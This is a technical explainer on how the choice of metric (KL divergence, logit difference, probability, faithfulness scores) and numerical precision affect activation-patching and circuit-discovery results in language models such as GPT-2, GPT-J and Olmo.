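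The KL scores for disabling components separately don't add up to the score for disabling them all together. Suppose disabling any one of ten components lowers the logit difference by 0.2 when $p$ is 0.5. Each scores 0.005, for a total of 0.05, but disabling all ten lowers the difference by 2 and gives a KL of 0.434, nearly nine times as much. As with probability, this gap could be mistaken for evidence of backup components, although the effects on the logits just add. The joint score can also be smaller than the sum. If disabling one component raises the difference by 1 and disabling another lowers it by 1, each scores 0.12, but disabling both leaves the output unchanged.

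With two candidate tokens, the slope of KL with respect to the patched logit difference is $P_{\mathrm{pt}}(a) - P_{\mathrm{cl}}(a)$. This slope is zero at the clean run, which is a problem for methods that estimate patching effects from gradients there. Denoising starts from the corrupted run, where the slope is not zero. If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, raising it by 0.1 in the corrupted run lowers KL by 0.090, while lowering it by 0.1 in the clean run raises KL by only 0.00023, nearly 400 times less. Weak components are therefore much easier to detect by denoising, provided their effect doesn't depend on other parts that are still corrupted.

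### Curves that look like steps

The square law complicates experiments that change an activation gradually. Giglemiani and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on random ten-token passages of web text and changed the residual stream at the last position, just before layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0). They moved it in 100 equal steps, either towards the activation from another passage or towards a random point drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. At each step, they measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the changed and unchanged runs and the straight-line distance between their final residual streams.

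Both curves stayed fairly flat at first and then rose sharply. On average, straight-line distance rose most steeply at step 41 when the target was a real activation and at step 52 when it was a random one. Giglemiani and colleagues call the flat part a plateau, where the model resists small amounts of noise. They write that they used distance for their main results because KL plots tend to obscure the structure of the plateaus.

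KL divergence can start flat even when the model has no plateau, because it grows roughly with the square of small changes. If the logit difference fell steadily from 3 to −5 over the 100 steps, the first ten steps would produce only 0.4% of the final KL divergence. A flat start on a KL plot is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores small changes. A flat start in straight-line distance is better evidence, because distance grows in proportion to small changes in the final residual stream. However, distance also includes movement in directions that hardly affect the predictions. Plotting a few individual logits alongside KL would show whether the output itself changes abruptly.

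### Ranking layers by KL, perplexity and cosine distance

Kangaslahti and colleagues compared KL with two other measures in a related problem. They started with a small "student" model trained to imitate a larger "teacher", and replaced the student's layers with the corresponding blocks of teacher layers. Each replacement gives a model of intermediate size without further training. This method transplants layers, whereas activation patching transplants activations, but both need a way to measure the effect of each replacement.

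The KLPatch algorithm tries replacing each remaining layer, keeps the replacement that brings the output closest to the teacher's, and repeats. It measures closeness by KL divergence on 64 text samples, with the teacher's distribution as the first argument. On a set of classification tasks, the resulting replacement order beat all 200 random orders for Qwen3-4B and Pythia-6.9B, and all but one for Qwen3-8B.

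Kangaslahti and colleagues then replaced KL with perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) or the cosine distance between the two models' final hidden states. Cosine distance did much worse than KL and perplexity. Perplexity came close to KL on classification, but KL was more consistent across models, especially on tasks where the model writes out an answer. They also tested every combination of replaced layers in two smaller pairs of models. The correlation between KL and perplexity was 0.981 for DistilBERT with BERT and 0.955 for DistilGPT2 with GPT-2.

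These correlations are high partly because of the setting. The teacher is the better model, so moving towards it is nearly always an improvement, and it matters little that KL can't distinguish better from worse. The replaced layers also change the output a great deal, so the correlations provide little evidence about the small effects of most single heads. The poor results of cosine distance are more broadly relevant because they suggest that similar final states don't guarantee similar predictions.

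The experiments also provide evidence that KL effects aren't additive in practice. Measuring again after every replacement worked better than measuring once, particularly on writing tasks. If each layer lowered KL by a fixed amount, a single round of measurements would give the right order for blocks of equal size. Even with repeated measurements, choosing the best layer one step at a time could fail. On Llama-3.2-3B, the KL order did far worse than replacing layers from first to last, until the researchers forced the algorithm to start with layer 1. They suspect the way the student was built is partly responsible for the failure.

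### Rounding errors in small scores

KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift in the output distribution, so many scores in a patching experiment are tiny. Standard code often computes these tiny scores inaccurately. KL can't be negative, but PyTorch users have reported negative values since 2019. The usual advice is to set them to zero, which hides the most obvious errors and leaves inaccurate positive values unchanged.

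When a patch has a very small effect, the computed KL divergence can be inaccurate because the terms of the sum nearly cancel. For example, if two tokens each have a clean probability of 0.5 and a patch shifts their logit difference by 0.001, the two terms are about +0.00025 and −0.00025, and their sum is about 0.000000125. In 32-bit precision, rounding the logarithms can introduce an error of up to about 0.00000006, nearly half of the true value. For a shift of 0.0001, the true KL is 100 times smaller but the rounding error is as large as before, so the result is mostly noise and can have either sign.

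Yang and colleagues measured errors in the KL scores used for circuit analysis. They used the auto-circuit library to ablate connections between components one at a time, then compared the library's KL score for each with a 64-bit calculation from the same logits. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or off by more than 10%. The tasks included IOI and "greater-than", in which the model completes a phrase like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The "top 1,000 correct" columns give the share of the 1,000 highest-scoring connections that the library's scores identify.

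| Task and model | Wrong scores, 32-bit | Top 1,000 correct, 32-bit | Wrong scores, 16-bit | Top 1,000 correct, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 19% | 100% | 81% | 96% |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 46% | 100% | 7% | 70% |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | 59% | 100% | 81% | 38% |

The 32-bit errors are alarmingly common but affect few conclusions. In the IOI experiment on GPT-2 small, no score above $10^{-6}$ was wrong. A KL of $10^{-6}$ corresponds, by the square law, to a shift of about 0.003 logits between two equally likely tokens, so the wrong scores belong to connections that hardly matter. A cutoff of $10^{-6}$ would misclassify 84 of about 32,500 connections in that experiment, and a cutoff of $10^{-4}$ would misclassify none. GPT-2 medium has more wrong scores because its scores are smaller, with a median of $3\times10^{-8}$ compared with $9\times10^{-7}$ for GPT-2 small.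 That comparison uses only one task and a 13% sample of the larger model's connections.

In 16-bit precision, the errors affect scores that matter. On GPT-2 medium, only 38% of the top 1,000 connections were correct. With a cutoff of $10^{-4}$, the library made the wrong decision on 9,829 of the 29,999 sampled connections. In the greater-than result, only 7% of scores were wrong but 30% of the top 1,000 connections were, so the share of wrong scores is a poor guide to the ranking's accuracy.

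Yang and colleagues repair the calculation by starting from the logits instead of from rounded probabilities. Let $w_v = \ln\big(P_{\mathrm{cl}}(v)/P_{\mathrm{pt}}(v)\big)$. They compute it from the differences between the clean and patched logits, which preserves small differences accurately, and then use

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v P_{\mathrm{pt}}(v)\,\big(w_v e^{w_v} - e^{w_v} + 1\big).$$

This equals the usual formula, because $P_{\mathrm{pt}}(v)\,e^{w_v}$ is the clean probability and the added terms $-P_{\mathrm{cl}}(v) + P_{\mathrm{pt}}(v)$ sum to zero over the vocabulary. But no term is negative, so large terms no longer cancel. In the example above, both terms are about 0.00000006 and add up to the right answer. With this method, none of the 32-bit scores were wrong, and 99.9% of GPT-2 medium's top 1,000 connections were correct in 16-bit precision.

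Correcting only the final KL calculation is not enough, because the softmax has already rounded the probabilities. In an experiment with two compressed copies of a Qwen2.5 model, Yang and colleagues gave a repaired KL function the usual 16-bit probabilities. It returned the correctly rounded result for those inputs on every token, but the KL values for at least 96% of the tokens were still off by 1% or more.

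A simpler remedy is to convert the logits to 64-bit numbers before the softmax and use the standard function. When Yang and colleagues compared different ways of running the same Qwen model, this agreed with their reference to within one part in a million, even for divergences below $10^{-10}$. On a graphics processor it took 1.2 to 4.9 times as long as the standard calculation, compared with 3 to 22 times for their own unoptimised code. (One setting needs checking in either case. PyTorch's `reduction="mean"` averages over the vocabulary as well as the prompts, so it divides the KL by a further 50,257 for GPT-2.)

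Neither remedy makes 16-bit experiments on GPT-2 reliable, because the model's own calculations are also rounded. Running the model in 32-bit precision therefore matters more than the choice of KL formula. On GPT-2 small, the median IOI score was $2.1\times10^{-4}$ in 16-bit precision and $8.8\times10^{-7}$ in 32-bit, so most of the 16-bit score is noise from running the model. Even when Yang and colleagues calculated the KL of the 16-bit outputs accurately, the resulting ranking correlated with the 32-bit ranking at only 0.63 on GPT-2 small and 0.39 on GPT-2 medium.

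### Infinite values

KL can also be infinite. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports this for Pythia-160M, where the softmax produced probabilities of exactly zero. The paper therefore leaves KL out of its main results, though it reports that experiments with KL did not lead to qualitatively different conclusions.

Softmax probabilities are always positive in theory, but the smallest positive number in 32-bit precision is about $10^{-45}$, so a token whose logit is more than about 104 below the top one gets a probability of exactly zero. If that token had a positive probability in the clean run, the formula divides by zero. In 64-bit precision the gap has to be about 745, but the paper reports zeros there too. The problem is far more common in 16-bit precision. In the experiment with compressed Qwen models, 38% of the probabilities had become zero, and one of PyTorch's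 KL functions returned infinity for about 98% of tokens.

These infinities appear when the code takes the logarithm of a small, nonzero probability that has been rounded to zero. Log-probabilities computed directly from the logits stay finite even when the probabilities are too small to store, so it is worth computing them this way before giving up on KL.

### Bounded and restricted versions

A metric with an upper limit prevents a few ruined outputs from dominating an average. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* uses one such metric, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the KL divergences of the two distributions from their average. In the made-up example, it rises from 0.495 for the corrupted run to 0.655 after patch D, close to its maximum of 0.693. The damage still shows, but as an effect of −0.16 instead of −7.73.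 For small shifts, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so it also follows the square law.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two runs' probabilities. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two runs give to the same set of tokens. For two candidate tokens and a small shift $d$, it is about $p(1-p)|d|$, so doubling a small shift doubles the score. But it saturates for large changes. The corrupted run already scores 0.892, and patch D raises this only to 0.986.

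A researcher can also limit the comparison to the answer tokens, as Vig and colleagues did when they compared distributions over only "he" and "she". For IOI, this means rescaling the probabilities of "Mary" and "John" to add up to 1 in each run, then computing KL. Patch C doesn't affect this restricted KL, as intended, but the metric depends only on the two runs' logit differences, so it misses the same changes that logit difference misses. Patch F again counts as a perfect recovery, and patch D, which recovers 50% of the logit difference, recovers 81% of the restricted KL.

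Splitting the full KL into parts avoids choosing between the two. The full KL equals the divergence in the names' total probability, plus the divergences within each group (the names and all other tokens), each weighted by that group's probability in the clean run.

| Run | Names against all other tokens | "Mary" against "John" | Among the other tokens | Total KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0 | 2.676 | 0 | 2.676 |
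| C: both names −4, in the clean run | 0.515 | 0 | 0 | 0.515 |
| D: all logits equal, in the corrupted run | 9.910 | 0.495 | 0 | 10.405 |
| F: names as in the clean run, "the" at 25 | 9.732 | 0 | 0.205 | 9.937 |

The first column shows whether the model still predicts a name, and the second measures the choice that IOI experiments usually study. The split requires a list of answer tokens, so it loses one of KL's main advantages, but it needs no extra model runs.

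## How component rankings change with the metric

The made-up examples show how the metrics can disagree, but not how often they do in a real model. Zhang and Nanda tested this by patching the same components on the same prompts while varying the metric and the method of corruption. They corrupted prompts by replacing tokens, as in the usual IOI pair, or by adding Gaussian noise, as Meng and colleagues had done.

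### Where GPT-2 XL recalls facts

Meng and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts in its middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda re-examined this using 145 pairs of prompts with equal numbers of tokens but different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" (Paris) and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" (Kyoto). On these prompts, the model gives the right answer an average probability of 49.0%, with a logit difference of 6.85. They restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at a time, at every token position, and summed the effects over all layers. The table shows the total for the last subject token divided by the total for the middle subject tokens.

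| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With token replacement, the last subject token accounts for 81% of the combined effect by probability but 55% by logit difference. With noise, the shares are 64% and 44%, so the position that matters more depends on the metric. The pattern also held for windows of 3 and 10 layers, and plots for the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J show the same tendency.

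The last subject token has a substantial effect in all four cases, so these results don't refute Meng and colleagues. But they weaken the stronger claim that the model processes facts mainly at that token, because the evidence for that claim comes largely from effects measured in probability.

The S-shape of the probability curve could produce a gap of this size. Suppose there are only two candidate answers, and the logit difference is −6.85 in the corrupted run and 6.85 in the clean run. One patch moves the logit difference 60% of the way from the corrupted value to the clean value, and another moves it 40% of the way. By logit difference, the stronger patch is 1.5 times as important. By probability, it is about four times as important, because it raises the correct answer's probability to 0.80, while the weaker patch raises it only to 0.20.

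Logit difference may also give the middle tokens too much credit. Patching a token may only remove evidence for the wrong landmark, as in Nanda's example of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio still falls by more than half with a noised prompt, which suggests no particular wrong landmark. The totals also include the first few layers, where Zhang and Nanda attribute the large effects to the first MLP, which strongly influences GPT-2's output on any task. Some of the credit on either metric may therefore be unrelated to recalling facts.

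The corruption method affected the results under every metric. At the last subject token, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak under token replacement. When Zhang and Nanda restored one layer at a time, they saw a weak peak in the middle layers or none. With noise and probability, the combination that Meng and colleagues used, restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high, respectively, as those from summing the single-layer effects. Some of this excess could arise because probability is a nonlinear function of the logits. But joint patching typically exceeded the sum by at least 20% on logit difference too, so the layers probably also interact.

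### Which heads GPT-2 small uses for IOI

For IOI, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second occurrence of the repeated name and restored one attention head at a time, averaging over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across all heads. The table shows how many heads they detected in five main classes, which contain 13 of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Duplicate-token and induction heads help the model detect the repeated name, and S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from it.

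| Corruption | Metric | Name movers (of 3) | Duplicate-token (of 2) | Induction (of 2) | S-inhibition (of 4) | Negative name movers (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Token replacement | Probability | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Token replacement | KL divergence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gaussian noise | Logit difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
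| Gaussian noise | Probability | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gaussian noise | KL divergence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With token replacement, all three metrics detect the same six heads. The only difference is that logit difference and KL divergence also detect 11.10 (layer 11, head 10), a negative name mover. With noise, the lists from logit difference and KL divergence differ by four heads.

The corruption method affects which heads are detected about as much as the metric does. Switching from token replacement to noise changes five of the detected heads when the metric is probability, three when it is KL divergence and one when it is logit difference. Logit difference is therefore the most stable of the three in this comparison, which covers one task in one small model.

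No combination detects more than 8 of the 13 heads, and every combination misses two of the three name movers, the heads that write the answer. Zhang and Nanda conclude that Wang and colleagues could not have found the full circuit without manual inspection and path patching, which restricts each intervention to the connections between chosen components.

Noise also gives one head the wrong sign. Head 0.10 helps the model detect the repeated name on ordinary prompts, but under noise it registers as a negative component when measured by probability or KL divergence. Its effect on logit difference is also negative, but smaller. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training. The name movers' attention to the correct name falls from 58% on clean prompts to 26% under noise, with 21% going to the other name. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovers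 104% of the logit difference after token replacement but only 49% after noise.

### How probability misses head 11.10

After token replacement, the answer has an average probability of 0.03, so a patch can lower it by at most 0.03. The heads' effects on probability have a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015, which puts the lower threshold for detection at

$$0.003 - 2\times 0.015 = -0.027.$$

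Head 11.10 has an effect of −0.022, lowering the answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.008. This is a drop of almost three-quarters, but the probability would have to fall to 0.003 for the head to count.

A helpful head can cross its threshold with a much smaller logit change than a negative head. The upper threshold is 0.033, so a helpful head only has to raise the probability from 0.03 to 0.063. If we treat these averages as values for a single prompt and assume that only the answer's logit changes, a helpful head needs to add about 0.8 to that logit, while a negative head needs to subtract about 2.3. Head 11.10 subtracts about 1.3. A helpful head of the same strength would raise the probability to 0.106, and its effect would be nearly five standard deviations above the mean.

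When noise is used to corrupt the prompt, the answer has a probability of 0.13 before the intervention, and the probability metric detects both negative name movers. When all the names are replaced by unrelated ones, the answer starts with a probability of only 0.0005, and the probability metric detects neither, although logit difference still can.

When the first "John" and "Mary" were corrupted and the second "John" was left unchanged, logit difference detected all three name movers and both negative name movers, whether the corruption used random names or noise. KL divergence detected all three name movers but neither negative name mover. Probability also missed both negative name movers, and with random names it detected only one of the three name movers.

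A patch can raise KL without limit, so the floor on probability can't explain KL's failure. When the answer is very unlikely, slightly lowering its logit alone should raise KL about as much as raising the logit by the same amount lowers KL. Zhang and Nanda don't explain the result, but KL also responds to changes in the probabilities of the other names and unrelated words. This may make the effects vary more across heads, which would make the threshold of two standard deviations harder to reach. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason not to rely on KL alone to find negative components.

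In this version of the experiment, no metric detected any S-inhibition heads. Corrupting a different word replaced most of the list, a larger change than any switch of metric produced. Zhang and Nanda's intuition is that changing the names but keeping their positions shows where the model processes the names themselves, while changing the second "John" shows how the model works out which name is the answer or where that name is.

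### Longer lists, and a reversed sign

Zhang and Nanda repeated the comparison on a four-layer attention-only model. The task is to predict the next argument name in a Python function's description. Using token replacement across 200 prompts, they detected seven combinations of head and position with logit difference, three with KL divergence and two with probability. All three metrics detected heads 3.0 and 3.6 at the last position, which earlier work had identified as the heads that move the argument's name there.

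With noise, logit difference detected 14 combinations, KL divergence detected five, and probability detected the same two as before. Detecting more combinations isn't necessarily better. Zhang and Nanda call the noise results quite noisy except when measured by probability. Probability tends to suppress small effects, which helped here but also caused it to miss heads that contribute earlier in the process.

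On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, with 300 prompts and token replacement, KL divergence came closest to earlier findings. Previous studies had identified heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1. KL divergence detected all four, along with 10.7 as a negative component. Logit difference detected the same four and 10.4 but not 10.7, so it doesn't always detect the most negative components. Probability missed 6.9.

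With noise, one head (6.1) even changes sign, helping according to probability and KL but hurting according to logit difference. This may be because the metrics combine the many possible years differently. The probability metric sums the probabilities of all correct years, so likely years dominate. Logit difference sums their logits and subtracts those of the wrong years, so a very unlikely year counts as much as the most likely one. A head that raises a few likely years and lowers many unlikely ones could therefore get opposite signs. But the noise results on this task show little localisation, so the reversal may also be chance.

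The contrast was even sharper on arithmetic problems in GPT-J with a different metric, taken from earlier work on this task. It averages the relative rise in the right answer's probability and the relative fall in the wrong answer's. Zhang and Nanda also found an extremely pronounced peak on this metric with token replacement. They traced the peak to the metric's division by the right answer's probability in the corrupted run, which is tiny. If that probability is 0.0001, a layer that raises it to 0.001 scores 9 on the first part of the metric, and one that raises it to 0.01 scores 99. A plot would show the second layer as dominant, although neither layer makes the right answer likely.

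### The same order but different conclusions

Two metrics can rank interventions in the same order and still lead to different conclusions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* patches GPT-2 small between IOI prompts that differ only in the order of the two names in the opening clause. A successful patch makes the model predict the repeated name. Some patches replace a whole activation, and others replace only its component along one direction. The table gives results for patches at the last position in layer 8.

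| Patched activation | Logit difference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, whole | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, direction that most shifts the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, trained direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
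| MLP, whole | −8% | 0.0% |

The patches rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them are very different. The trained MLP direction has a third of the effect of the trained residual-stream direction by logit difference and about an eighteenth by flipped predictions. The paper favors logit difference, the more sensitive measure, because circuits often have several components that send the same signal. Three components that each removed about half of the logit difference would together reliably change the answer, even if none did so alone.

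Yet the paper's other experiments suggest that the model doesn't normally use this MLP direction. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The trained direction combines a disconnected part, which differs between the prompts but can't affect the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but hardly differs between the prompts. Patching along this direction uses the differences in the disconnected part to activate the dormant part. Removing the disconnected part cuts the score from 46.7% to 13.5%, even though patching that part alone has no effect. A researcher who counted only flipped predictions would probably have dismissed this direction, but wouldn't have learned why it was misleading, because no output metric can distinguish a pathway that the model uses from one that the patch created.

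The third patch in the table has an average logit-difference score of 111.5% but flips only 45.1% of predictions. This contradicts the paper's interpretation of an average above 100%, which is that the patch makes the model prefer the repeated name more often than not. The score averages one ratio per prompt, so a minority of prompts with large ratios may be enough to raise it above 100%.

The choice of metric can also change which layer appears decisive. In Heimersheim and Nanda's GPT-2 medium example, layer 15 appears decisive by the answer's rank and layer 17 by its probability, while someone using the logit difference might reasonably conclude that no layer is decisive. The sweep uses only one prompt, so it illustrates the problem but can't show how common it is.

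### Multiple-choice answers in Olmo

Wiegreffe and colleagues found that logits and probabilities gave the same main result in a larger model. They took questions that Olmo 7B Instruct answered correctly and reordered the options so that another letter became correct. They then replaced the model's state at the last position with its state from the reordered question, one layer at a time, and plotted both measures for all four letters. Layer 24 was decisive on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text, and on a simple task where the model is told a colour and only has to give the letter of the matching option. Patching individual heads traced the effect to a single attention head in that layer.

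They also multiplied the state after each layer by the unembedding matrix to get the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Layers 26 and 29 increased both the logit and the probability of the predicted letter the most. The two metrics differ most clearly at layer 31, which boosts all tokens, an effect that appears only in the logits. Patching shows where the model's choice of letter is determined, while the projections show where that choice becomes visible in the vocabulary.

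Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the predicted answer letter ended up with nearly all of the probability when the prompt included three worked examples, but not when it included none. Overall accuracy was similar in both cases. They compute accuracy by comparing only the four answer letters with one another, so probability on other tokens can't affect it.

### Evidence from later models

Few studies appear to have repeated Zhang and Nanda's comparison on models larger than GPT-J, the largest they tested. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work from 2025 that also concluded that each combination of method and metric detects a different incomplete set of heads on IOI. This supports the original result, but only on the same task.

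Work on factual recall still uses a mixture of metrics. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) plots both logits and probabilities for EuroLLM. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses logit difference for models that send each token through only some of their MLPs. For the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the answer is "Virginia" and the foil is "Milan". Because Virginia is a state and Milan is a city, this comparison can also give high scores to components that only promote state names in general.

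*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again finds an important MLP site at the last subject token, in four models, including some that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It uses the same kind of noise as Meng and colleagues. Disabling MLPs and a gradient-based method both identify the same site, which is better evidence for its importance than another noise experiment. The paper also finds that localisation tends to be sharper for facts the model is confident about, so it compares models at similar levels of confidence. This helps separate a real difference between models from a difference in their starting probabilities. The peak in the masked models is still weaker in this comparison.

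Two studies from 2026 report that changing the metric made little difference. One of them, *Weight Patching*, ranks heads and neurons by an output measure, KL divergence, and by an internal measure, how closely an internal vector matches a reference vector. The top 20 heads and top 200 neurons are largely the same under both measures. The paper doesn't compare either measure with logit difference in this comparison.

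*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) compares logit difference with a "directional" KL divergence. It studies how adding a vector to a model's activations affects whether the model refuses a request. Ordinary KL from the corrupted run would give a high score to a connection that moves the output away from both the corrupted and the clean distribution. The directional version therefore subtracts the divergence from the clean run:

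$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\mathrm{co}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{pt}}) - \mathrm{KL}(P_{\mathrm{cl}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{pt}}).$$

The paper finds only marginal differences between this metric and logit difference. The algebra makes the agreement less surprising. Writing out both divergences gives

$$C + \sum_v \big(P_{\mathrm{cl}}(v) - P_{\mathrm{co}}(v)\big)\,z_v,$$

where $z_v$ is a token's logit in the patched run and $C$ doesn't depend on the patch. The softmax denominator cancels because the weights add up to zero. Directional KL is therefore a generalised logit difference in which each token's weight is the change in its probability between the two runs. In the made-up IOI example, it equals exactly 0.892 times the ordinary logit difference. It would also give patches D and F the same undeserved credit. The close agreement shows that two tokens capture most of what matters in this setting, but it isn't an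 independent check on logit difference.

### Why the metrics disagree

Some disagreements between metrics arise because probability is bounded. This is the most likely explanation when a component clearly affects the logits but has little effect on probability, and the answer's probability was already close to 0 or 1. Changing the corruption can test this explanation. Switching to noise brought head 11.10 back onto the list, although noise also introduced its own errors. Measuring log-odds in the original experiment would be a cleaner test because it leaves the prompts unchanged.

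Thresholds can turn a small numerical difference into a disagreement about whether a component matters. If the standard deviation in the IOI experiment had been 0.012 instead of 0.015, the threshold would have been −0.021, and head 11.10's effect of −0.022 on probability would have passed it. The standard deviation is computed over all heads, so a few strong heads can raise it enough to exclude a weaker one. Accuracy has a similar problem. During the training of Olmo 7B, accuracy on the colour task rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 steps, but the logit differences between the letters kept growing long afterwards. Publishing the effect of every component, not just the detected ones, lets readers check how close the others came to the threshold.

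The metrics can also differ when a token outside the chosen pair has substantial probability. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo 7B Instruct's intermediate layers first assigned noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not among the options. The model switched abruptly to the right set of letters at layer 29. The logit difference between Q and Z can't show this, but the probability of Q is low as long as A, B, C and D take up much of the total. Plotting the most likely token outside the pair, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did, is a simple way to notice such cases.

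Some rankings differ even under the same metric because the experiments test different things. In Olmo, patching between prompts that differ in the position of the right answer points to layer 24, while patching from lettered to numbered options, with the position unchanged, points to layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position and layer 29 the symbol for that position.

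*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) finds a similar split for IOI in GPT-2, using two definitions of a head's indirect effect, NIE and PIE. Name mover 9.9 ranks first by PIE but twelfth by NIE, and four backup heads fall from ranks 4–12 to 15–128. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them, head 5.5, is by PIE, because the altered prompt contains three different names and so has no repetition for these heads to detect. The PIE ranking from this experiment is therefore unsuitable for studying how the model notices a repeated name, whichever output metric it is based on.

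## Scoring and searching for whole circuits

A ranking of single heads doesn't show whether the top-ranked ones can carry out the task together. To test a whole circuit, researchers usually run the model on the clean prompt with everything outside the circuit ablated, then compare the output with the full model's. The closer the two outputs are, the more faithful the circuit. The measured closeness again depends on the metric.

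### Recovered logit difference and KL

With logit difference, the usual score is the share of the full model's preference that the circuit retains:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{mean LD of the circuit}}{\text{mean LD of the full model}}.$$

With KL divergence, the score is the mean over prompts of $\mathrm{KL}(P_{\mathrm{full}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{circuit}})$. A perfect circuit has a recovery of 100% and a KL of 0.

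Some studies first subtract the fully ablated model's logit difference from both the numerator and the denominator. This matters when the replacement activations themselves raise one answer's logit above the other's. For instance, with activations from a name-swapped prompt, a circuit that gives both names equal logits scores 0% on the simple ratio but 50% after the subtraction, as patch D did earlier. Replacement prompts with three unrelated names largely avoid the problem, because they leave the ablated model with little preference between the original names.

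Recovery can be high despite large errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the mean. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 on each of two prompts, while the circuit has 6 on one and 0 on the other. Recovery is 100%, although the circuit gives both names the same probability on the second prompt. If the two names are the only candidates, the KL divergence is 0.10 nats on the first prompt and 0.50 on the second, so the mean is 0.30. KL is never negative, so errors on different prompts can't cancel.

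Mean absolute error prevents this cancellation too, and is 3 logits in this example.

Negative components cause a related problem. Suppose the helpful heads contribute 5 to the logit difference and the negative heads contribute −2, so the full model's logit difference is 3. A circuit with all the helpful heads but no negative ones has a logit difference of 5, a recovery of 167%. With two candidate names, its KL divergence from the full model is only 0.05 nats, because the probability of the right name is already about 95% in the model and rises only to about 99% in the circuit.

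A less complete circuit can score better. If it leaves out the negative heads and two-fifths of the helpful contribution, its logit difference is exactly 3, so recovery is 100% and the two-name KL is 0 on every prompt. KL prevents errors on different prompts from cancelling, but errors within the same prompt can still cancel. Removing the circuit's components one at a time, or testing the circuit on prompts where the negative heads are more active, could reveal the omission.

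### The case for KL, and an objection

Conmy and colleagues argue for KL mainly because logit difference has no upper limit, which a circuit-search algorithm can exploit. When they searched for IOI circuits with a high logit difference, some small circuits reached more than 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. These circuits perform the task more strongly than the model does, so they don't describe it accurately.

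Searching for a circuit that matches the model's logit difference is an obvious correction, but Conmy and colleagues found it unstable. In one run of an early version of their algorithm, the circuit's logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0. Whenever the difference was above the target, removing a useful component brought it closer, so the algorithm discarded components that it would have kept at another point in the run. With KL divergence, minimising the metric is the same goal as matching the model. They call KL the least flawed metric they tried, but add that results vary too much between tasks for a general conclusion about the best method.

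The main objection to KL is that it penalises circuits, as it does single components, for failing to reproduce details unrelated to the task. Replacement prompts with the same grammar as the original reduce this problem. But if they contain other names, they may make those names more likely, which affects KL but not the logit difference between the two original names.

This part of KL can be large, judging by Conmy and colleagues' measurements of the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found manually. The circuit's mean logit difference was 3.24, which is 79% of the full model's 4.11, and the KL divergence was 0.44 nats. If the two names had been the only candidates and the logit difference had fallen from 4.11 to 3.24 on every prompt, KL would have been 0.008 nats, less than a fiftieth of the measured value.

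The rest must come from differences between prompts, changes in the probabilities of other tokens, or both. Differences between prompts would be a fault in the circuit that recovery doesn't show, while changes in other tokens may be irrelevant to the choice of name. Total KL doesn't distinguish the two, but splitting it by groups of tokens, as described earlier, would.

### The same circuit under different tests

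The score also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined the IOI circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Wang and colleagues had reported 87% recovery for this circuit. The original test replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages over about seven sentences per template, and left the circuit's heads untouched only at the token positions where the circuit uses them.

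Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised recovery substantially.
- Replacing activations with those from a single other prompt, instead of an average, lowered it, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated heads.
- Ablating at every token position consistently lowered it.
- Averaging over more sentences steadily raised it.

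Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at specific positions, the median prompt scored well over 100%. This test matches the original hypothesis most closely, because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at specific positions. Miller and colleagues suggest that such scores would have made the original researchers less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different connections.

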